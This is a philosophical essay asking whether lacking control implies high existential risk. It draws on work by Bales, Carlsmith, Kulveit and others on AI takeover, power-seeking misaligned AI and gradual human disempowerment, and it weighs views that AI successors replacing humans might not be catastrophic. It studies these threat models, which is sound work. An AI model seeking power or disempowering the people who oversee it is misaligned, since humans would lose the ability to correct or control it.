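# Does a Group That Lacks Control Over Its World Face High Existential Risk?

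## The question and the meaning of control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster from which humanity's prospects would never recover. People who write about such risks, especially those who focus on artificial intelligence, often infer that a group is in grave danger if it will lose control over its world. Whether that inference is sound depends a good deal on what control means and who has it instead.

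A short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, illustrates the problem well. It took place in the comments on Vasco Grilo's post *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024), which linked to a paper by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter that *AI Magazine* later published under the same title (2025). Cohen and Hutter argue that an AI system that learns to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept extinction if they did.

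Matthew Barnett, a commenter, agreed with the conclusion but disliked the reasoning. He wrote that nobody has ever taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history is little evidence of what people would do if they could. He expected imitators to be safe mainly because they would be weak, and he doubted that weakness would keep them safe in the long run. Grilo asked what time span he meant. Grilo wrote that people 500 years ago arguably had little control over people now, "but this alone does not imply a high existential risk 500 years ago." He also quoted the economist Robin Hanson on how calmly people accept that their descendants will differ from them.

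Barnett agreed with Hanson and offered a different comparison. He said future AIs may threaten biological humans the way industrial societies threaten hunter-gatherers, as humans become a smaller and smaller part of the world. He granted that this might not be very bad morally, or even count as an "existential risk", because humans are not the only beings who matter. When Grilo pressed him, he said he meant only long-term scenarios.

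Grilo and Barnett were comparing different kinds of groups. Grilo compared a generation with its successors. The people of 1524 had no say in the world of 2024, but they were long dead by then, so the people who came to run it could not hurt them. Barnett compared two groups alive at the same time, where the stronger can take the land and food on which the weaker lives. The potential losses also differ. A high existential risk in 1524 would have been a risk to the whole human line, including everyone who would descend from the people then alive. When an industrial society destroys a hunter-gatherer people, the rest of humanity survives. Both men can therefore be right about their own cases. Neither case settles what would happen to living humans who shared a planet with more powerful AI systems, since such systems would be successors in one respect and neighbours in another.

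### Power over people and power to do things

"Control" and "power" cover several relations that do not always occur together in practice. Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes them in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He discusses AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power from humans, but his distinctions apply to any two parties. He first separates power over others from power to do things. One person has power over another, roughly, to the extent that the first can get the second to do things the second would not otherwise do. A person has power to do things to the extent that they can take a broad range of actions. Bales is most interested in one part of this power, the capacity to build a flourishing life.

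Neither kind of power has to come at someone else's expense. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach sets the training regime and decides who plays where. The players do many things they would not otherwise do, but they consent to this, and the coach uses the position to sharpen their skills and advance their careers. It would be odd to call them disempowered. The example for power to do things is a researcher who finds a cure for cancer. The cure enables both the researcher and the patients to do more, because it makes the researcher rich and the patients healthy.

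Disempowerment, in Bales's scheme, comes in three forms:

- **Domination** is subjection to another's illegitimate power. The power need not be used: a servant whose master happens to be kind is still at the master's mercy. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests.
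- **Incapacitation** is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life: to get food and shelter, form friendships, do something worthwhile.
- **Disenfranchisement** is the loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. If AI systems disenfranchised humanity, no human process would play a central part in how society developed, whether a worldwide vote or the whim of a single dictator.

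Bales uses these terms to show that one argument for humans losing power relies on two different meanings of "power". On this argument, power has a "dual nature", so that whenever one party gains it another loses it, and since AI systems will gain power, humans will lose it. But the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power to do things, since money and technology help with almost any goal, and that kind of power has no dual nature. Bales writes that power over others does have one. Strictly, his own example of the coach contradicts this, and the claim holds only for domination, where one party's illegitimate power is the other's subjection. A gain in power to do things can still hurt other people, for instance when somebody buys up land or ore in limited supply, but that has to be shown case by case, from what the stronger party takes and how much it leaves.

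Control here means the ability to steer how one's world develops. A group that lacks it, a position Bales calls disenfranchisement, may or may not live well. He describes a future in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galaxy-scale civilisation. Humans would have no say in the broad course of events, but they might have perfectly good lives. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this should count as disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate the choice of word from the judgement of whether the situation is bad.

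A less powerful group is one that could not prevail if a stronger group's aims conflicted with its own. Such a group can still have influence if the stronger group listens to it. A group can also lack control without facing a stronger group, if no one controls the world.

### A citizen, a child and a pensioner

These conditions are only loosely connected, even in ordinary cases. A citizen of a small, rich state, for example, has one vote in a country that cannot decide which wars the great powers fight or what they put into the atmosphere, and that would lose a war with any large neighbour. She has almost no control at the scale of the world, and she belongs to a less powerful group. Yet she may live better than most citizens of the great powers, and she and her compatriots decide a good deal at home, much like the humans in Bales's galaxy. Whether she lives under domination is harder to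 say. She does if the neighbour could do as it pleased with her country without answering to anybody, even in decades when it behaves well. It is much less clear that she does if treaties and allies really do hold the neighbour back.

A small child has less control than almost anyone. Parents decide where the child lives and what it eats, and the child could not feed or house itself if they stopped providing for it. Most children are still fairly safe. On the view that power is legitimate when its holder uses it for the good of the person under it, ordinary parents do not dominate their children. If the parents are violent, or one day walk out, the child has no less control than before but is in many times more danger, which seems to make this the most instructive of the three cases. The risk depends on how the stronger party is disposed towards the child, and on what relatives, teachers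 or courts would do if that party harmed or abandoned the child.

The pensioner once had more influence and has given much of it up. He no longer earns, and he depends on younger people for his income and medical care. He can still vote, but the young can outvote him. Barnett raised this case himself, after Grilo had compared people born before and after 1960. In Barnett's example, the young could vote to cut medical spending, which could cause some older people to die early, or to raise taxes on accumulated wealth, which the old disproportionately hold. Barnett thinks things like this have happened many times. These are real risks in the ordinary sense, but they would not destroy the old as a group, so a person could accept everything Barnett says about them without concluding that the old face anything like an existential risk.

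### Does anyone control the present world?

If losing control is dangerous, it would help to know who has control now. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs the standard argument for catastrophe from superhuman AI and then looks for weaknesses in it. In one step of the argument, AI systems gradually come to control the future as they accumulate power and resources. Grace objects that "control" is a vague concept, and that it is not zero-sum although the argument seems to treat it as if it were. She does not develop the point, and she guesses that more thought would clarify the concepts without endangering the argument, so her objection is better read as a warning than as a refutation.

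Two of her other examples support the warning. Elephants are far cleverer than gnats, but they do not rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over the environment. Being more capable than another party therefore does not guarantee control over it. The other example is large corporations, which do things far beyond the ability of any individual, seek power, and have goals that differ from those of humanity at large. Much of the standard argument still holds if "corporation" replaces "AI system", yet few people regard corporations as an existential threat. Grace allows that there may be good reasons to treat the two cases differently, for instance that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent. But she holds that the argument then has to include those reasons.

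*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) attempts a more systematic definition of control. It reports that people who write at length about losing control to AI often never define the term. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then attain them reliably, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. The last condition rules out cases such as the sunrise. Humanity wants the sun to rise tomorrow, and it will, but humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun would come up whatever anyone did. A group can likewise get everything it wants for centuries without being in control, because events happen to go its way.

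Chin and colleagues argue that control comes in degrees and is always relative to somebody and to some level. One person may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it, and a loss at a minor level need not reach higher ones. This fits the citizen of the small state, who has a good deal of control over her own life, a little over her country's laws and almost none over the world. Chin and colleagues also use a broader notion of control than the one defined above. It includes the ability to get food and see friends, which Bales would discuss under incapacitation. Some of what they call loss of control is therefore a loss of the means to live well, which is unrelated to steering civilisation.

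Chin and colleagues name four requirements for an entity, such as humanity, to control its world. It must be able to set and reset its goals. It needs a working loop of observing its surroundings, deciding what to do and intervening. It needs enough capacity to cope with obstacles. And the goals of its parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. Individuals and firms often meet these conditions fairly well, but humanity as a whole meets them only occasionally. It set out to eradicate smallpox and succeeded, but no body routinely sets goals for the species, and states spend much of their effort frustrating one another.

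Some writers go further and deny that there is any control to lose. Chin and colleagues cite the view that humans never had it, and also the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can perturb a political system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that their disagreement with the theorists is partly about framing. If a government can observe what is going on and reliably get roughly what it wants by intervening, then it has imperfect control, and we need a word to distinguish it from a government whose interventions do nothing. That seems right. But even the moderate version of the sceptical view makes it hard to infer danger from powerlessness. If control over the world has always been limited and dispersed, then nearly everyone who ever lived has lacked it, and lacking it cannot by itself be a sign of unusual danger.

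An answer to this depends on the difference between a world that nobody steers and a world that somebody else steers. AI could lead to either. Chin and colleagues stress that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. In the present world, however scattered control may be, humans still make the decisions, and many of them care whether humanity survives. Bales calls this a safeguard against extinction, and disenfranchisement by AI systems with no concern for human flourishing would remove it. So a person in 2024 and a person under AI rule might have equally little influence over history and still differ in how safe they are, because of who makes the decisions.

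### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (reproduced on the Alignment Forum's page *Existential risk*). Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes it in terms of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case on both accounts, but they also cover other outcomes.

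Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is extinction that comes too early. Second, the definition would miss outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level for good, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world, or climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people from then on. In each case, humans survive but lose most of what they might have achieved.

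Greaves also points out that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Humans might evolve into another species, or artificial intelligence might replace them and have the properties that made humans matter, which on her account are intelligence and sentience. Even a takeover by AI systems that feel nothing might not be a catastrophe, on her view, if those systems went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Barnett's remark that his scenario might not deserve the title "existential risk" rests on the same idea. Grilo used a different standard. He would say that AI posed a great risk to humans if he expected them to suffer significantly more than people do in typical lives while they lost control over resources. Depending on the standard, the same future could be an existential catastrophe, a sad end for one species,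 or a fairly uneventful transfer of wealth.

Existential catastrophe here means human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. That definition cannot apply directly to hunter-gatherers, because humanity survived the end of many of their peoples. For them the corresponding event is the destruction of the group by killing, disease, deprivation or the loss of what it lives on. A people can also cease to exist because its members freely join a larger society over several generations, but that needs to be counted separately.

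Loss of control and catastrophe are distinct but easy to confuse. In the abstract of a paper that Chris Leong (2024) shared in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung claims that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100, and he gives extinction as his example of such disempowerment. Extinction would end human influence, but humans could also lose their influence and survive, so an argument that they will probably lose it does not by itself show that they will probably go extinct.

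### The inference and its premises

The inference at issue goes from "this group lacks control" to "this group faces high existential risk". As it stands the conclusion does not follow, and anyone who finds the step persuasive must be supplying something in between. Barnett's comparison suggests what that is:

1. The group lacks control: it cannot steer how its world develops.
2. There is a stronger party, against which the group could not prevail if their aims conflicted.
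3. At some point the stronger party's aims, or the side effects of what it does, will threaten something the group needs in order to survive.
4. When that happens, nothing will hold the stronger party back, whether its own concern for the group, the cost of acting, or the resistance of others.
5. The result will be the destruction of the group, with no recovery. If the group is humanity, that is an existential catastrophe.

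With the word "alone", Grilo is objecting to people who infer the conclusion directly from the first premise. The earlier cases show where the argument can fail. In a world that nobody steers, the first premise is true and the second may be false. For a child with ordinary parents, the first two are true and the third is mostly false. When the young vote to cut the pensioner's care, a version of the third and even the fourth may be true of him, but the fifth is still false. Bales imagines humans who keep weapons so destructive, and so safe from a first strike, that AI systems decide the Earth's resources are not worth the fight. In that case the first three premises could hold, but the fourth would fail.

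Barnett's distinction between ability and desire separates the second premise from the third. The second premise is about what the stronger party could do, and the third is mostly about what it wants. The third also covers side effects, because a stronger group can ruin a weaker one without wanting anything from it. Ability and desire require different kinds of evidence, and no amount of evidence for ability can substitute for evidence of desire.

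The premises do not cover every danger. A world that no one controls could fall into a war or an environmental collapse that no party wanted, and people would then die from lack of control even though no stronger group had prevailed over them. This is a second way to reach the same conclusion, but it needs its own argument for why such a world should tend towards disaster rather than something tolerable.

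Two different conclusions also tend to pass under one name. Write L for "the group lacks control" and D for "the group is destroyed within a given period". The weaker conclusion is that powerlessness raises the risk:

P(D given L) > P(D given not L)

The stronger conclusion is that powerlessness makes the risk high, say above one in ten:

P(D given L) > 0.1

The weaker claim can be true even if the stronger one is badly wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that losing control raised a group's chance of destruction within a century from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The tenfold increase would be a good reason to want control back, but the group would still almost certainly survive the century. Bales's point about the lost safeguard supports the weaker claim, but it doesn't establish how high the risk is.

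Even the weaker claim, that less control means more risk, does not automatically hold. It depends on who would have control instead and how well they would use it. A group that controls its world can also wreck it, and lacking nuclear weapons removes the risk that a group will destroy itself with them. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society is very different from the loss of democratic control.

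Grilo needs only one clear case of a group that lacked control and faced little existential risk to show that the first premise is not enough. The people of 1524 are probably such a case, though humanity's survival is evidence, not proof, that the risk was low. Barnett's claim is larger and needs more support: a stronger party, a threat from that party, and a long time. Time matters because a risk is high or low only over some period, and a yearly chance that looks negligible can add up to a large one over several centuries. Two people could therefore agree about every danger of the coming decade and still disagree, as Grilo and Barnett partly did, about whether humanity's risk is high.

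## Whether losing control is itself an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. If the ability to steer the future is part of humanity's potential, then permanently losing control is itself an existential catastrophe, even if everyone is still healthy and well fed afterwards. One can then argue from powerlessness to existential catastrophe without showing that a stronger party has hostile aims or that nothing would restrain it.

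If permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe by definition, then concluding that a group likely to lose control faces high existential risk adds nothing to the premise. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that humanity will permanently lose control this century, and that in one in ten of those cases the new rulers would kill or starve the humans. The risk of human destruction by this route is then 3%, but under that definition the existential risk is 30%. Both figures follow from the same beliefs, but someone who hears "30% existential risk" and pictures mass death overestimates the chance of it by a factor of ten.

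The definition also has to be about humanity as a whole. Every generation permanently loses control when it dies, and nobody thinks this is an existential catastrophe for humanity. The definition does not work for smaller groups either. A people that permanently loses its self-government suffers a grave wrong, but its members may survive and keep their way of life. The inference also starts from a group that *lacks* control, which may be temporary. So even if the definition were acceptable, it would not answer Grilo's point about people 500 years ago.

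### Carlsmith's last premise

The argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI does not usually take this short cut. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the step from disempowerment to catastrophe as a separate claim that could be false. His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them.
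2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

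Carlsmith gives the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, a probability of 95% given the other five, and adds that he hasn't thought about it very much. The premise wouldn't need a probability if disempowerment were a catastrophe by definition. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) later treat it as a separate claim too, and the second labels it "Catastrophe".

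The last premise makes little difference to Carlsmith's original estimate. The first five probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40%) multiply to about 5.4%, and the sixth lowers this to 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving a new figure for the last premise. But someone who accepted his other original probabilities and gave only a 50% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe would get 2.7%, about half his original estimate.

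Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as any event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilisation could realistically develop. Whether losing control to AI systems meets this definition depends largely on what they would do with the future, so he considers whether they might do something good.

Carlsmith rejects the hope that all sufficiently intelligent minds will come to share the same values because those values are right. If somebody programs an AI system to lose at chess, he argues, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win. The hope that powerful agents will find it useful to cooperate is harder for him to assess. But he notes that intelligent, strategic humans have committed plenty of atrocities, and he thinks it unwise to rely on such incentives when the AI systems are much stronger than the people hoping to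 benefit. He also mentions that the systems might be conscious, feel pleasure, satisfy their own preferences, or share some human values. He does not pursue these possibilities, which matter most to Barnett and Hanson, so his 95% estimate seems least secure against their objections.

Carlsmith's further reason is about choice. He limits the premise to *unintentional* disempowerment. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems may be right and that some of them may have just claims to political rights. He also denies that humans have some deep right to power over the systems they build. But he wants people to choose to share power deliberately, understanding what they are doing, rather than have AI systems force it on them before people are mature enough to choose well.

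I doubt that this supports the premise directly, since a good future that nobody chose still counts as good on his definition. But it does bear on the odds of a good future, because people who choose their successors carefully are more likely to get good ones than people who lose a struggle against whatever systems happened to be strongest.

Carlsmith's 95% estimate also assumes that the first five premises are true. In that scenario, misaligned AI systems have already done enormous damage and taken power that people wanted to keep, which is evidence about how they would use it. A world in which people handed over power to AI systems that treated them well would need a different estimate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* makes a broader claim, about "permanent human disempowerment" in general, and Carlsmith's figure doesn't transfer to it.

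### Loss of potential without loss of comfort

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about a world where AI systems gradually replace humans in the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power. They say permanent disempowerment would be "an irrecoverable loss of potential" and hence an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to think that losing control would be an existential catastrophe. The first is that people who cannot command resources may eventually be unable to feed themselves. This is a prediction about what would happen after humans lost control, so it needs evidence. The second reason applies even if no one goes hungry. Humans might keep considerable wealth through capital ownership or a basic income while their share of economic influence shrank towards nothing. Eventually, almost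 all economic activity might go into things like vast computing infrastructure that serves no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues hold that this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life did not fall below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen.

That comes close to making loss of control a catastrophe by definition. But they are more relaxed about culture. They imagine human art and tradition flourishing at the margins of a culture that AI systems mostly produce, and they call this "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry instead that humans would be less able to stop harmful ideologies and practices from spreading.

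The two passages are easiest to reconcile if the economic case is so bad because of the size of the waste. An economy many times larger than today's, devoted to calculations that benefit nobody, would squander resources that could have supported an immense number of good lives. If the AI systems spent those resources on something worthwhile, humans would have just as little control, but most of the waste would be gone. So the example shows that losing control can mean losing most of humanity's potential, but not that the two are the same.

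### Who else could have a good future

Barnett hesitated to call human decline an existential risk. Whether it counts as one depends partly on whether the risk is to "humans" or to "humanity". Grilo wrote of a risk to "humans" and avoided "humanity" because some people use that word to include other beings. If "humanity" includes AI systems, a transfer of power from humans to them might be a change within humanity.

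Bostrom's definition also allows for humans losing control to AI systems without an existential catastrophe. It covers Earth-originating intelligent life, which would arguably include AI systems that humans built on Earth, unless "life" has to mean biology. If those systems survived, such life would not have been annihilated. But the outcome could still be an existential catastrophe if they went on to do nothing of value, because the definition also covers permanently and drastically curtailing such life's potential. Ord's view is similar. As Carlsmith points out, Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. This test is stricter than Bostrom's, because a system could be highly intelligent without being a moral agent.

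Hanson is willing to accept successors who differ a great deal from people today. In *Robin Hanson*, an Info-Tech Research Group podcast episode, he said that values have changed so much over history that he places little weight on the future sharing his. He mainly wants a large civilisation that grows in capacity and wisdom, full of individuals who are about as content, or find their lives about as meaningful, as most humans ever have. His book *The Age of Em* describes one such world, in which computer emulations of human brains form a vast and competitive economy. Hanson saw it as a fairly positive picture, while many readers saw a dystopia. However, a galaxy of machines that felt nothing and pursued nothing worthwhile would not meet his standard.

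Bales gives a different kind of counterexample, in which humans flourish on Earth while AI systems occupy the rest of the galaxy. Because the humans still exist, no successor has to make up for their loss. If their position counts as disempowerment at all, it may not be bad.

These objections seem to me enough to defeat the definition, but they weaken Carlsmith's premise much less. AI systems *could* have lives worth caring about, but it doesn't follow that the ones that actually took power would. Carlsmith says that people have very little idea how to identify which artificial systems deserve moral concern. That ignorance may be a reason to be less than 95% confident, but it is hardly a reason to expect things to go well.

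### Four ways it could turn out

It helps to separate an outcome's effect on humans as a group from its effect on the potential of humanity, in Ord's wide sense of the word.

| Outcome | A catastrophe for humans as a group? | A catastrophe for humanity's potential? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans prosper but decide nothing | No | Only if most of what they could have achieved goes to waste |
| Humans die out and worthwhile successors flourish | Yes, unless people freely joined the successors | No |
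| Humans die out and nothing of value follows | Yes | Yes |
| Humans lose control and later regain it | No, if they survive as a group | No, unless the damage lasts |

**Humans prosper but decide nothing.** In Bales's galaxy, whether potential is lost could depend on events that the people on Earth never see. If the AI civilisation contains a great many good lives, the outcome is a catastrophe in neither sense. If it contains nothing of value, the outcome may be an existential catastrophe by Carlsmith's definition, although no human is any worse off than today. Carlsmith also doubts that humans could share power stably with misaligned AI systems that had long-term goals, since such systems would have a reason to keep adding to their power. If he is right, this outcome might only be a stage on the way to a worse one, but that would not change the verdict on a version that did last.

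**Humans die out and worthwhile successors flourish.** If the successors killed the humans or took what they lived on, they destroyed a group, which is a monstrous crime even if good lives follow. But humanity's potential survives if "humanity" is meant in the wide sense. Someone who cares specifically about the human species, or about their own grandchildren, can reasonably find this outcome terrible and still agree that the loss is smaller from an impartial point of view. If people had instead chosen to move to the new form of life, as some might in a world of brain emulations, nobody would have destroyed the group.

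**Humans die out and nothing of value follows.** Carlsmith, Barnett and Hanson could all agree that this outcome is an existential catastrophe. Civilisation need not collapse for it to happen. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has eliminated human consciousness, with plenty of technology and activity but nobody to enjoy it.

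**Humans lose control and later regain it.** If humanity recovers with its prospects roughly intact, this is not an existential catastrophe, because an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. It could still be among the worst things that ever happened. A century of AI rule might kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the survivors free to build a good future. People living through that century would not know whether their loss of control was permanent, so they could not tell whether it was an existential catastrophe. They could tell at once if the term meant a drastic fall in the *expected* value of the future, an option Carlsmith discusses. But humanity could then recover from an existential catastrophe, which most definitions rule out.

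Humans lose control in all four cases, but the cases range from a catastrophe in both senses to a catastrophe in neither. Anyone who still counts the loss of control itself as a catastrophe has to say that the first case is worse than it looks because control is valuable even to people whose lives are going well.

### What exactly would humans lose?

A problem for that reply is that humanity as a whole has rarely controlled the course of events. If nobody has had that control, it is hard to see how AI systems could take it away.

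Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans even though no single human or human institution rules the world. Chimpanzees never steered the world before humans came along, so they had no such control to lose, but their fate came to depend on the decisions of another species. Humans could end up in the same position without ever having steered history. Disempowerment in this sense means low standing relative to another species, which is not obviously a loss of potential, because whether potential is lost depends on what the stronger species does.

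Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that economies, states and cultures have always needed human workers, soldiers and believers, which has limited how badly they could treat people. Even systems that committed atrocities depended on humans, and those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Humanity could lose this protection whether or not it was ever in control. That loss would make catastrophe more likely, but it would not itself be a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that there is often no external reference point for measuring how well a society serves its members, and that culture shapes what people want. This makes it difficult to say how much control or satisfaction people have now, and so how much they would lose.

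The most direct reply is that humans would lose the *possibility* of steering their future, even if they have never made much use of it. An infant has made no decisions about its life, but anyone who ensured that it never could would be taking something important from it. Humanity might learn to cooperate on a much larger scale in the coming centuries, and could then decide together what sort of future it wants. A permanent loss of control would remove that chance. Carlsmith wants humanity to have time to mature before making the big decisions for much the same reason.

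I think this is right, but how much the chance is worth depends on how likely humans were to take it. According to Carlsmith, Ord deliberately doesn't specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. If a future is open as long as somebody could bring it about, however improbable that is, then a wonderful future remains open under AI rule too, because the AI systems could choose to create it. Carlsmith compares this to the sense in which it is open to him to jump out of a window, though he won't.

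Any estimate of the loss therefore has to include the probability that humans would have learned to steer their future. Suppose that a future they steered well would be worth 100 units, one in which they drifted would be worth 10, and AI rule guarantees a future worth 10. If humans had a one in five chance of learning to steer, their prospects were worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. AI rule then loses them 18 of the 28 units, or almost two thirds, which most people would call drastic. If the chance was only one in fifty, their prospects were worth 11.8, and the loss is about 15%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that someone with a low opinion of humanity's ability to cooperate ought to be less troubled by losing the chance to steer, unless AI rule would also be worse than drift.

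If an existential catastrophe is any drastic fall in the expected value of the future, then just learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as one. Carlsmith points out this odd consequence but does not try to resolve it. A better definition would require that an event close off good futures that humans had a realistic chance of reaching. A permanent loss of control might well meet that requirement, but the death of a generation does not, because its descendants still have the chance to learn to control their world.

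## The comparison with past generations

Every past generation has permanently lost control of its world. Its children took over the farms, the armies and the courts, held somewhat different values, and would have won any fight with the surviving old people. At 25 years to a generation, this has happened about 20 times since 1524 and some 8,000 times in the past 200,000 years. Anyone who treats lack of control as a sign of high existential risk has to explain why none of these cases ended in an existential catastrophe.

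The comparison with past generations is the strongest argument against inferring high existential risk from a lack of control, but people use it to support two different conclusions. The first is that humans who hand over control to AI systems need not expect much harm, because people who hand over control to their successors rarely come to much. The second is that people accept being displaced by their children, so in fairness they should accept AI successors on the same terms. Grilo needs the first conclusion, because he is arguing about how high the risk is. Hanson, whom he quotes for support, argues mainly for the second, which doesn't show that the risk is low, since people can accept something dangerous.

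### Hanson's argument about descendants

In the remarks that Grilo quotes, Hanson asks people to forget about AI and consider whether they expected to control their other descendants' values, never to clash with them, or to win every clash. Hardly anyone did. People expect their biological descendants to become more powerful than they are, to think differently, and to win any conflict between them. They have watched this happen for generations without minding much. But when the descendants are AIs, people want assurance that there will never be a conflict, that humans would always win it, or that the AIs' values will never change. Hanson sees no good reason for the higher standard.

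He has made versions of this argument for more than a decade. Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, described the problem of AI values as a conflict between generations. People teach their children values, he wrote, but are revolted by the idea of brainwashing them until they can no longer question what they learned. He was also wary of the global control needed to stop any team from creating descendants without officially approved values, though he thought such "value totalitarianism" should be among the options. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he attributes the double standard to instinct. People evolved to fear strange and powerful others who live alongside and compete with them, he argues, and recent progress in AI has triggered that fear. But in his view future AIs are "literally our descendants",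 and fighting one's descendants because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake.

An obvious objection to calling AIs our descendants is that they have no DNA and do not belong to our species. Hanson replies in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, of which evolution by DNA is only a special case. He may be right about the term. But a reply to his 2012 comment, written on behalf of Muehlhauser and Salamon, points out that one can also call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our "child". Engineers copy weapon designs, vary them and keep the ones that work, so a bomb might even count as a descendant in the technical sense, but that would not make it any less dangerous.

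A behaviour that evolution favours can also be unsafe for parents. In some species of spider the young eat their mother, and natural selection favours this because more of the young survive. Indulging her descendants is not an evolutionary mistake for the mother, even though it kills her. Even if Hanson is right about selection, living humans would still want to know what their AI descendants were going to do to them.

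Hanson contrasts wariness of "co-existing rivals" with indulgence of descendants, and he counts future AIs as descendants. But they could also be rivals, as the impatient adult sons of many kings were. AI systems that do not exist yet are not rivals today, but once they are running they will share a planet with the people who built them.

In the introduction to *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview with Hanson, Richard Hanania reports that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually, with rulers who are unlikely to be much like us. Yet Hanson gives less than a 1% chance that a sudden takeoff in AI capabilities will end the world. These views are consistent because he distinguishes losing control from being destroyed. But his estimate covers only a sudden disaster, not what artificial rulers might do to humans later.

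### Was the risk low 500 years ago?

Grilo's comparison works only if humanity really was fairly safe in 1524. The best evidence comes from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Their main piece of data is that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years without going extinct. Suppose that natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, have the same chance μ of wiping out humanity every year. The chance of surviving for T years is then:

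(1 − μ)^T ≈ e^(−μT)

If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, humanity would have had about two chances in a billion of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues calculate how high μ could be before humanity's survival became implausibly lucky. The limit depends on how small a chance of survival one accepts as plausible, and on whether one counts only our own species or the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years. The last column below converts their yearly limits into limits for 500 years.

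| Track record | Rule out a risk if it made survival less likely than | Highest yearly risk left | The same risk over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 3.5% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.6% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.06% |

These are upper limits, and the real risk could be far below them. Only a species that survived could do the calculation, which might bias the data, but Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues conclude that this is unlikely to change the limits. They also find that the limits are consistent with how long mammal species and earlier human species typically last.

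Grilo is right about natural hazards. For people alive in 1524, these made up nearly all the risk of human extinction, because nobody then had a weapon that could end the species. But over the next 500 years their descendants built nuclear weapons, and Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues say their limits do not extend to such new risks. The same method tells us very little about nuclear weapons, because humanity's survival for the 81 years since the first nuclear explosion rules out, at the one-in-ten cut-off, only yearly risks above about 1 in 35. Some of the danger to humanity after 1524 therefore came from descendants whom nobody in 1524 could control, and nobody knows how large that danger was. Grilo's example is safest if it covers only the risk during the lifetimes of people alive in 1524.

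The limits also apply to hazards rather than to stronger agents. As far as anyone knows, *Homo sapiens* has never shared the planet with a clearly more capable species, so its survival is no evidence of how it would fare if it did. The figures would also be the same if a thousand individual peoples had been destroyed, because the species survived.

### Why the young do not destroy the old

The 500-year comparison tells us little about how powerful groups treat weak ones, because today's majority never had the chance to treat the people of 1524 badly. Some philosophers think we can still wrong the dead, for example by breaking promises we made to them, but we cannot deprive them of the food they needed to survive.

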